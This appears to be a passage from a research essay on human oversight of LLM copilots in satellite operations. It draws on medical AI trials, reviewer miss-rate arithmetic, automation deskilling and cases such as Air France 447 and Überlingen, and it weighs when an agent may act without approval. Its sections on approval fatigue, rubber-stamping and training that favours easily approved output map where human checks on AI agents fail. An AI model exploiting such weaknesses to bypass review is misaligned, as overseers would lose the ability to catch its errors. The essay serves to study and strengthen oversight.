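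Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or bad, so most of the unjustified responses must have been to good advice, and the most common problem at Penda was that clinicians ignored some or all of the AI's good advice.

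Having a language model check a person's own draft does not always help. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two clinics in Nigeria, where health workers drafted a plan for each patient, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor examined the same patient separately and later judged both versions without knowing which was which. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback was helpful, but the doctors saw little or no improvement.

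The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and drugs were about as likely to move the health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly more likely than chance to choose the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that human review did not screen out the weaker advice.

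| Trial | When the AI's advice arrived | How often it was bad | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | With the case, if the doctor chose to look | In half the cases, by design | Scores 14 points lower than with correct advice |
| Kenya, 2025 | After the clinician had written each part | No harmful advice in an audit of 100 uses of an earlier version | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Kenya, 2026 | As above | 4% of the red alerts reviewed | Better records; no significant change in treatment failures |
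| Nigeria | After the worker had drafted a plan | About half the recommendations on tests and drugs moved away from the doctor's plan | Little or no improvement |

The Pakistani trial compared bad advice with good advice, while the Kenyan studies compared a mostly reliable tool with no tool, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. People can follow an adviser into most of its mistakes and still do better than they would alone, provided the adviser's mistakes are rare and their own are common. The order of work may also have helped in Kenya, since clinicians had to commit to a decision before they saw any advice. The results from Nigeria suggest that committing first is not enough when the advice is poor and the person receiving it cannot tell.

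In both Kenyan studies, the model was catching people's errors, so neither study shows that people are good at catching a model's. An approval gate on a satellite reverses these roles, because the copilot drafts the command and the controller has to find any mistakes. To copy Penda, a control room would have the controller write the diagnosis and the copilot raise objections. It would then lose much of the time that SpaceHMchat is meant to save and need staff who can diagnose faults unaided.

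### Does a person improve on the model alone?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combinations tended to fall short on decision tasks and do better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A person who cannot tell when to overrule a better AI will sometimes overrule it when it is right.

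Later trials with doctors mostly fit this pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and they did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the third, from 2026, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

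An approval gate can still help when the model is better than the controller. These experiments measured average performance, whereas a gate exists mainly to stop a few disastrous commands. A controller who can only block a command also has fewer ways to do harm than a doctor who can replace a right diagnosis with a wrong one. Rejecting a good command delays the work if the satellite can safely wait, but it can be as serious as approving a bad one if the satellite's last battery is running down.

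### The arithmetic of review

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on three things:

errors that get through = number of diagnoses × the model's error rate × the reviewer's miss rate

The miss rate is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer approves. SpaceHMchat located faults with 89.43% accuracy, so 1,000 of its diagnoses would contain about 106 errors. A reviewer who misses 10% of them approves about 11, and one who misses half approves about 53. The table adds two hypothetical models that are more accurate.

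| Model's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 diagnoses | Reviewer misses 10% | Reviewer misses 50% | Reviewer misses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.43% | 106 | 11 | 53 | 95 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A better model always means fewer errors if the miss rate stays fixed, but it may not. If operators replaced today's model with one that was 99% accurate, and their reviewers relaxed until they missed 90% of errors instead of 10%, nine errors would get through instead of 11, and nearly all the benefit of the better model would be lost.

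This can happen even when reviewers are careful. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of wrong diagnoses but also rejects 5% of correct ones. With SpaceHMchat's accuracy, the reviewer would reject 95 wrong diagnoses for every 45 correct ones, so about two rejections in three would be justified. With a model that is 99.9% accurate, the same reviewer would reject about 50 correct diagnoses for every wrong one. After a few months of false alarms that delayed repairs and annoyed colleagues, a sensible reviewer would demand stronger evidence before objecting. They would then raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the real errors.

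Reviewers also get less practice at spotting mistakes as mistakes become rarer. A reviewer who sees one wrong diagnosis a year has much less chance to learn what these mistakes look like than one who sees ten a week.

The medical experiments do not measure the size of this effect, because wrong advice was common in them. The affected doctors in Pakistan received wrong advice on half their cases, and in the radiology experiment the advice was wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Doctors who see that many mistakes have a good chance of becoming suspicious, yet many still followed the bad advice. A controller who has approved 500 correct diagnoses in a row is unlikely to have a lower miss rate.

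A control room could measure its own miss rate by planting known errors in diagnoses of simulated faults. By the same rule that applies to clean test records, a team that caught all of 30 planted errors could claim a miss rate below about 10%. But unless the planted errors were as rare as real ones, they would keep reviewers more alert than usual, and the test would understate the miss rate in ordinary work. At one planted error per 1,000 diagnoses, a test with 30 errors would take 30,000 diagnoses.

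### Reviewers who rely on the model's evidence

The miss rate can differ from the reviewer's own error rate. Suppose the reviewer would diagnose 900 of the 1,000 faults correctly without help. If the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the model's, both would be wrong on about 11 faults. But both may confuse the same things, such as a failed current sensor and a dead battery. If the model is also wrong on 60 of the 100 faults the reviewer would misdiagnose, up to 60 of the model's errors could get through.

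That reviewer at least forms a separate opinion. A reviewer who starts from the model's explanation is less likely to disagree, because the model has already selected which readings to mention. SpaceHMchat's published diagnosis of battery pack 2 cites the pack's zero current as evidence of an open circuit. A reviewer who checks the telemetry will find that the current does read zero, but a failed sensor would give the same reading. The check shows only that the model copied the number correctly, though the reviewer may take it as confirmation of the diagnosis.

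Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a language model. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a source that seemed to support it, doctors who had been wrong at first accepted a correction 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a source. But doctors who had been right at first resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with such a source, compared with 92% without one.

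If satellite reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss about 69 of SpaceHMchat's 106 errors when they thought the cited sources supported the advice, and about 8 when they didn't. These numbers are only illustrative. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the advice, so some may have seen support because they already believed the advice. Still, the result raises a concern about copilots like SpaceHMchat, which attach citations to their maintenance advice so that people can check it.

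Visual explanations do not reliably solve this problem either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's decisions did not remove the effect. Dutta and colleagues found that explanations improved performance on spacecraft faults. However, explanations can help people accept bad advice as well as good.

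The trial in Nigeria shows that a reviewer's judgment depends on where their information comes from. Academic doctors who read only the written notes rated the AI-assisted plans more highly, but doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no difference. The academics could judge whether a plan fitted the notes, but not whether the notes had left something out. The same limitation weakens the 2025 result from Kenya, where reviewers saw only records. In a control room, someone who reads the copilot's summary is like the academics, while someone who starts from the raw telemetry is closer to the doctors who examined the patients.

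Independent checking takes time, and people have little of it when a fault is urgent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI as its output becomes harder to verify. People are therefore likely to be most tempted to skip an independent check on the faults where it would be most valuable.

### Lessons from coding agents

Programmers deal with approval requests more than most people, because coding agents often stop to ask before editing a file or running a command. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers get approval fatigue and also take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's plan to match what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Some grow so distant from the code that they struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

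The rate at which people approve requests is a poor measure of how carefully they read them. If 95% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 95% of them, and so might someone who rejects 5% at random. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many harmful requests each approved. The time people spend on each request is also useful, since nobody can evaluate a long command in half a second.

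Several differences between flight controllers and programmers should lower the controllers' miss rate. Programmers can usually undo a bad edit, so approving it quickly is often a reasonable risk. They also want the agent to finish their own task, which gives them a reason to let it continue. Flight controllers send commands that may be irreversible, follow written procedures, and have colleagues who watch the same telemetry. The number of requests also matters, because someone who reviews ten commands a shift has time to read each one, while someone who must approve one every few seconds does not.

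These advantages depend on how an operator uses the agent. If one junior controller had to approve SpaceHMchat's repairs for a whole constellation, they would start to face a stream of requests like a programmer's. Training might not prevent the same habits, since the developers who took shortcuts were experienced and the doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning to question a language model. A controller could take similar shortcuts, such as trusting the copilot's description of a command instead of reading the command itself, or assuming the command is safe because the digital twin flagged no problem.

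## Do operators keep the skills they need to take over?

A controller who works with a copilot has to catch its mistakes and take over when it fails or cannot identify a fault. Taking over means diagnosing the satellite from raw telemetry, perhaps after years of approving the software's diagnoses. LLM agents are too new in control rooms for anyone to know whether controllers keep that skill, but industrial plants, cockpits and hospitals have faced the same problem with older kinds of automation.

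### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation can erode the skills operators need to take over. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when the automation cannot cope. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets less practice and is probably less skilled than average when a takeover is needed. This is usually when something is wrong with the plant, and handling it takes more skill than average.

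The finer points of physical skill, such as timing, fade first. When experienced operators moved a process to a new level, they made few adjustments and it settled smoothly, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. A once-experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections.

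Diagnostic skill has a similar weakness, because people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They also develop that knowledge by acting and seeing the result. A controller who once knew how a failed current sensor differs from a dead battery may need time to work it out again, and may not have that time when the satellite is in shadow.

Even operators who have kept their skills may not know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly takes over from a machine has had no such preparation.

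Endsley and Kiris tested this loss of situation awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI, which then failed. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide without it. Participants had better situation awareness when they had kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the shift from working through a problem to passively receiving an answer.

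In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. More automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but it worsened situation awareness and people's performance when the automation failed. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went from analysing information to helping choose the action. A copilot that only suggests what is wrong with a battery may therefore be safer in this respect than one that, like the German Aerospace Center's agent, also drafts the command.

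These experiments support Bainbridge's account of what happens at the moment of failure. They are weaker evidence about how skills fade over years, because a laboratory session cannot reproduce that decline. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined case studies from three fields and found that the ironies had persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable.

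### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes how the automation returned control to the two copilots while the captain was resting.

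The autopilot disconnected, followed soon afterwards by the system that adjusts engine thrust. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling (losing lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the pilots received a series of messages about the consequences and none about the disagreement itself.

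| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins |
| Under 1 minute | The aircraft leaves the range of conditions in which it can fly normally |
| About 1 minute 30 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| About 2 minutes | The aircraft is falling steeply, and recovery may already be impossible |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

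The original fault, a wrong speed on the pilots' displays, lasted about a minute at most, and the engines and control surfaces worked throughout. Even without the autopilot, the aircraft would have stayed almost level with no nose-up or nose-down input, so the pilot at the controls mainly needed to make small corrections to keep the wings level. Instead, the pilot pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, lost speed and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither copilot mentioned it.

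BEA found that the copilots had never trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Ordinary flights did not give them this practice, because pilots did not fly manually at cruising height. The copilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming.

They also did not understand what was happening. According to the BEA, they probably never realised that they had lost only their airspeed readings. The pilot at the controls may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast, or that it could not stall. The belief that it could not stall would have been nearly right with the normal protections on.

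The accident fits Bainbridge's account in most respects, but BEA's findings suggest that the copilots had never been taught to fly manually at high altitude, rather than forgetting how. Poor design also contributed. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low, then started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Pilots with more practice might have coped, but these pilots might have too if they had been given a clear message about the airspeed.

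In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The court included inadequate pilot training among the known risks the companies should have dealt with sooner, according to Airways' *Air France Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash*. The ruling is not final, because Airbus is appealing to France's highest court (Airbus, 2026). But it suggests that an organisation may be held responsible for leaving its operators unprepared, even when the operators' own actions contributed to an accident.

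### Doctors before and after AI

The most direct evidence on AI and lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

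Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Inexperience doesn't explain it either, since each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

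But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust as easily for the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

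The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 22.4% when they worked without it and 28.4% before it was introduced. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. If the doctors had become worse only when working without AI, one would expect their AI-assisted rate to exceed 28.4%. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both later rates. Another possibility, suggested by Budzyń and colleagues, is that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors in the comparison group worse.

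"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word for the drop, even if the AI caused it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a few months, and they use this to rule out other effects of time. The same argument counts against a rapid loss of skill from AI. They propose that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a problem of attention, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

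van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) replied to the study in a letter to the same journal. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, takes the opposite view to Budzyń and colleagues and describes the Okumura study as reassuring. Experts cited by The Decoder wanted more rigorous studies, but also recommended monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI. These precautions are sensible while the question is open, because a hospital that waits for proof may discover that its doctors have lost skills only when the AI is unavailable.

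### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to LLM agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They reason that people who hand work to an agent have fewer chances to look for evidence, question an answer or build knowledge of the task. These people become passive monitors, lose track of what the agent is doing and approve its actions less carefully.

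LLM agents raise a possible problem that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Developers often train models on human feedback and may treat an approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever output is fluent and easy to skim, training could favour agents that produce more of it, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

Mitchell and colleagues present no new experiment in their position paper. They draw on older research that supports the claim that people lose situation awareness when a machine does the work. For LLMs, their evidence includes developers' own accounts of tedious reviewing and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who used an LLM to write essays. They infer from these findings that a trained controller who reviews an agent's work for a year becomes worse at reviewing, but the evidence does not show this. They call for research on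 how people's abilities change in different workplaces.

The training loop is a further inference. The loop depends on developers using approvals as feedback without checking their quality. An operator can prevent it by freezing the model or training it only on diagnoses that experts have confirmed.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. That makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out. The effect on operators' skills probably depends on how they oversee the agent. A controller who only clicks "Confirm" gets very little practice at diagnosis, unlike one who diagnoses each fault before reading the agent's answer.

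### Where would SpaceHMchat's future experts come from?

Under SpaceHMchat's division of work, junior staff handle routine faults and experts handle difficult ones. This suits today's experts, who learned the hardware before the copilot existed, but later experts may not develop the same skills. Bainbridge raised this concern about automated plants in 1983, when the people monitoring the machines were former manual operators who relied on skills their successors would not have.

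The problem is harder for junior staff. Routine faults are good training because they are common and experts can check the answers, but the copilot would do most of the diagnosing. Reid and colleagues warn that the route to expertise may disappear if organisations fully automate junior roles. With SpaceHMchat, junior staff would keep their jobs but could lose the part of the work that teaches them to diagnose.

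A shortage of experts would also damage the copilot, because Di and colleagues designed it to depend on specialists' rules and examples. An operator that stopped producing specialists would eventually have nobody to correct the model or take over from it.

Di and colleagues expect the opposite effect: that sharing knowledge through the copilot will help both assistants and experts learn faster. This is plausible, because an assistant who reads a well-explained diagnosis every day might see more kinds of fault in a year than an apprentice on a single satellite would in ten. But they report no test of what the assistants learn, and an explanation helps them learn only if it is correct.

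A large constellation should provide plenty of practice. Suppose each of 42,000 satellites had one power fault a year, and the operator set aside 5% of the faults for trainees to diagnose without the copilot. That would provide 2,100 practice cases a year, or about two a week for each of 20 trainees, with an expert or the copilot checking their answers afterwards. The operator would lose a small part of the time the copilot saves, and could choose faults that were safe to leave for an hour. An operator with three satellites would have far fewer faults to practice on and would depend much more on simulation.

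### What might keep people ready?

Bainbridge recommended **simulator training** where operators cannot practise on the real plant. A simple simulator can teach how a process normally behaves, but learning to react fast requires a realistic one. The ground rig that Di and colleagues used to test SpaceHMchat could also train people. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need practice in working out a problem from what they know. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

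Air France 447 shows how simulator training can fall short. The copilots had practised losing their airspeed readings a few months earlier, but the exercise included none of the many fault messages displayed in the accident. Trainees also more or less knew which failures to expect, so they did not experience the shock of a real one. BEA recommended regular exercises in manual flying near and during a stall, including at high altitude. For a control room, this suggests unannounced exercises in which the LLM copilot fails, or gives a confident wrong diagnosis, while other alarms are sounding.

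**Periodic manual work** gives people practice with real equipment. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Some operators may welcome it. At one automated plant, managers had to be present at night because the staff otherwise switched the process to manual. Satellite controllers could practice diagnosis without sending any commands, by working through some of the day's telemetry with the copilot turned off.

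The colonoscopy study gives some reason to doubt that a few practice cases a week would preserve operators' skills. After the Polish doctors began using AI, they still did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, which is far more unaided work than a few cases a week. If AI caused their performance to decline, regular manual work did not prevent it. The decline may have had another cause, in which case the study is not evidence of deskilling. Either way, the study does not show how much practice is enough.

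**Rotation** can mean moving people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with AI and without it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both. The evidence that rotation helps attention is better than the evidence that it preserves skill. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Changing tasks more often than once a shift should therefore help someone who monitors a healthy satellite. Alternating between work with AI and without it closely resembles what the Polish doctors were already doing, so the same doubt applies.

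**Forming a judgement first** gives controllers practice during ordinary work, because they have to diagnose a fault before seeing the copilot's answer. The Kenyan and Nigerian trials gave mixed results on whether this improves decisions, and they did not measure whether people kept the ability to work alone. The method takes time, so a control room might require it only for a random sample of faults and for commands that would be hard to reverse.

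To find out whether any of these remedies works, an operator can test people without the copilot. Controllers could diagnose a set of simulated faults before the copilot arrives, then equally difficult new ones every few months. Comparing their scores with those of a similar team that did not yet have the copilot would help separate the copilot's effects from those of a busy season or a change in the satellites. Tests would need to include junior staff who had never worked without the copilot, because their scores might stay steady at a level too low to take over safely.

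## When may a machine act without asking, and could an LLM agent qualify?

Some decisions must be made too quickly for even skilled controllers, and engineers have given such decisions to machines for decades. Nearly all of these machines are bounded automation, so their record is weaker evidence for LLM agents than it first seems.

### Four systems that act without asking

| System | Trigger | What it may do | Why a person is too slow | How engineers test it |
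|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft fault protection | A reading stays outside its limits, or no command arrives from Earth for a set time | Switch to backup equipment, turn off non-essential loads, point the panels at the Sun and wait | The spacecraft may be out of contact, or hours away by radio | Simulated faults on ground equipment before launch |
| Starlink collision avoidance | The predicted chance of a collision passes a threshold | Shift the satellite's orbit slightly | The fleet makes hundreds of manoeuvres a day | SpaceX reports manoeuvre counts to its regulator but has published little about its tests |
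| Reactor trip | Typically, two of four sensor channels show power, pressure or coolant flow outside its limits | Drop the control rods into the core | Power can rise dangerously within seconds | Technicians check the channels in turn and time the falling rods |
| Aircraft collision warning (TCAS) | Another aircraft is roughly 15 to 35 seconds from coming too close | Direct the pilots to climb, descend or level off | A controller would have to notice, decide and reach a crew by radio | Large numbers of simulated encounters, then trials with airlines |

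NASA's New Horizons probe shows how fault protection can let a machine make itself safe without asking, while leaving the repair to people. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the probe was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and radioed Earth. A message and its reply took nine hours at that distance, so nobody could have approved the switch in time. Engineers then worked out what had gone wrong and had the probe ready again within three days.

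Waiting for instructions is not always safe. Engineers programmed New Horizons to recover from a fault during the flyby itself and carry on observing, because a probe that stopped to wait would have lost its only chance to observe Pluto. The spacecraft still made no decision of its own, since people had decided before the encounter how it should respond in each part of the mission.

A reactor trip is simpler. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, and cutting the current lets the rods fall and stops the chain reaction within seconds. A power failure has the same effect. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, an operator had to do so about half a minute after the automatic signal, because the circuit breakers that should have cut the current had stuck. The operator was a backup to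 the automatic trip and had no power to delay it.

Starlink's satellites need autonomy because there are so many of them. SpaceX told its US regulator that they made about 144,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, or one every two minutes. The company originally set the threshold for manoeuvring at a collision risk of one in 100,000, ten times stricter than the threshold many operators use, and has since tightened it. This caution is practical because a needless manoeuvre uses only a little propellant.

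False alarms do little harm in most of these systems: a needless reactor trip loses some electricity, and a needless safe mode loses some science. The stopped battery is different because fixing it means closing a protective switch, which may not be the cautious response. The switch can open without human approval because opening is cautious. The precedent therefore supports opening the switch automatically much better than it supports letting an LLM agent close it.

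### When the machine and the person disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was covering two workstations alone, and maintenance work had disabled part of the system that should have warned him. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS directed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

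Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS while the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. TCAS units on two aircraft exchange signals so that one crew climbs while the other descends, but this works only if both crews obey. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, and repeated his instruction.

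Germany's accident investigation agency, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the rules on TCAS had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, which gave the crew a reason to put the controller first. International rules changed after the accident and now require pilots to follow a TCAS direction even when a controller tells them to do the opposite.

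This is a problem for anyone who takes "absolute human control authority" literally. Giving the controller priority was dangerous because he had older information and could not see much of what was happening. But machines should not always have priority. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software reacted to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died. TCAS deserves priority because engineers have tested the specific directions it gives in the specific situation where pilots must obey them.

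If two satellites are on a collision course and both dodge, they may dodge into each other. Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, Starlink satellites move out of the way and NASA's spacecraft keep to their course. An agent that manages batteries would need an equally definite rule. If it starts turning off equipment while a controller is sending commands based on older telemetry, the two sets of commands may each be sensible but harmful in combination. One remedy is to let only one of them command the power system at a time and to show the controller which one has control.

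### The case against asking every time

Requiring approval has a cost as well as a benefit. For a given fault, an agent should ask first only if

risk that a bad command passes review + risk of loss while waiting < risk of a bad command without review

Suppose an agent operating a satellite would send a fatal command in 2% of faults if it acted alone, and a reviewer would cut that to 1%. If the satellite has a 5% chance of being lost while the agent waits for an answer, asking raises the risk of loss from 2% to 6%. If that chance is only 0.1%, asking lowers the risk to 1.1%. The same agent should therefore act alone in the first case and ask in the second.

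**Signal delay** makes waiting more dangerous. *PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) reports that a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, typically has only three to five radio contacts a day, each lasting five to ten minutes. In a study it cites of 178 CubeSat missions, only 48–65% were still working after two years. A quicker response to the first fault might have saved some of the others, but the survival figures don't show how many.

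Communication delay is a reason for autonomy only on board the spacecraft. An LLM agent in a control centre has to wait for the same radio contact as the human operators, so removing human approval saves only the minutes a person would spend deciding. Those minutes matter during a ten-minute contact, but not during the hours between contacts.

The second argument, made by Halliwell (2026) in *AI is ready to run spacecraft*, is that **large constellations** will become increasingly difficult for people to run as they grow. Di and colleagues built SpaceHMchat for the same reason. The argument is convincing for Starlink's collision manoeuvres, which happen every two minutes, but less so for serious faults. If each of 42,000 satellites had one power fault a year, there would be about 115 a day. Checking each repair for 20 minutes would take 38 hours of work a day, or about five people on eight-hour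 shifts. There may be too few experts to diagnose every fault unaided, but a large company can afford to have somebody check the dangerous commands.

The third is **human error**. In August 1988, a controller sent a faulty sequence of commands to Phobos 1, a Soviet probe on its way to Mars. By most accounts, a single character was wrong, and the computer that normally checked commands was out of service. The sequence turned off the thrusters that kept the solar panels facing the Sun, and the probe ran out of power.

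NASA lost its Mars Global Surveyor through a more complicated chain of faults. In June 2006, operators trying to correct an earlier mismatch in the orbiter's settings wrote data to the wrong place in its memory. Five months later, a routine movement of the solar panels set off a series of alarms. The orbiter turned to an angle that left one of its two batteries in direct sunlight, and the battery overheated. The orbiter's software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging that battery. Both batteries went flat. The memory error had also left the antenna pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter could not report the problem.

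A NASA review board found in 2007 that the operators had followed their procedures, but that the procedures were not good enough to catch the mistakes. It also found that the orbiter's safety response did not check whether its new position would overheat anything. The spacecraft was lost because of how its bounded automation responded to the initial human error.

These losses show that human approval is fallible, and they are a reason for better automatic checks on commands. An independent program that compared each memory address with the intended one might have saved Mars Global Surveyor without a language model. An LLM agent could make the same mistake as the operators. It might also have noticed that a hot battery in sunlight is probably not overcharged, which the onboard system failed to do. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this case.

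**Driverless cars** offer the strongest evidence that a complex machine can do better than people without asking for approval. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Requiring a person to approve each turn of the wheel would make the cars useless and probably more dangerous.

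Waymo did the analysis itself, but it draws on far more experience than any LLM agent has in spacecraft operations. Its cars also have to handle more unplanned situations than a circuit breaker does, since nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street. Still, they do only one job, and they encounter its common difficulties thousands of times a day. Serious faults are rarer on satellites, and satellite operations have no equivalent of human drivers on similar routes to compare an agent with.

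Waymo's freeway service shows the limits of such evidence. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back the traffic. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted. A good average over hundreds of millions of miles had not shown how the cars would behave in an unusual situation. The same limit applies to satellite operations, where the hardest faults are unusual almost by definition.

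### Language models at the controls

Researchers have tested language models as spacecraft pilots mostly in Kerbal Space Program, a video game with fairly realistic orbits. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes language-model agents that came second in both editions of a contest in which software had to catch a spacecraft that tried to escape. Entrants scored well for getting close, arriving slowly and using little fuel and time.

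The model received positions and speeds as text and chose which way to fire the thrusters. Ordinary software first calculated the two craft's relative direction of motion, because the models were bad at arithmetic with large numbers. With only basic instructions, GPT-3.5 failed in 37.5% of runs, mostly by issuing commands in the wrong format. After the researchers added a worked example and asked it to reason step by step, no runs failed, and its average closest approach was between 15 and 22 metres, depending on the scenario.

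Carrasco and colleagues also trained the open model LLaMA-3-8B on flights by a simple steering program. Its average approach distance fell from 141 metres to about 30, slightly better than the 36 metres achieved by the program it learned from. A conventional controller averaged 48 metres in earlier published tests, and a human player averaged 6. LLaMA took more than three seconds to choose each action, which made its flying jerky. This loses points in a chase through empty space but could cause a collision near a space station.

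Maranto (2024), in *LLMSat*, gave GPT-4 a whole mission in the same game. The model controlled a probe orbiting Enceladus, an icy moon of Saturn, and could adjust the orbit, set alarms, take measurements and send messages to Earth. It attempted three missions five times each:

| Mission | Successful runs | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Take one temperature reading below 100 km | 4 of 5 | Took the reading at 146 km |
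| Take two readings from different orbits | 2 of 5 | Left the moon's gravity altogether |
| Recognise that the software cannot land the probe to collect a sample | 3 of 5 | Used fuel before realising that it could not land |

In the failed run of the first mission, GPT-4 correctly lowered one side of the orbit to 95 km. It then took the reading while the probe was still on the other side, even though the software reported the probe's altitude as 146 km. GPT-4 had all the information it needed, so better sensors would not have helped.

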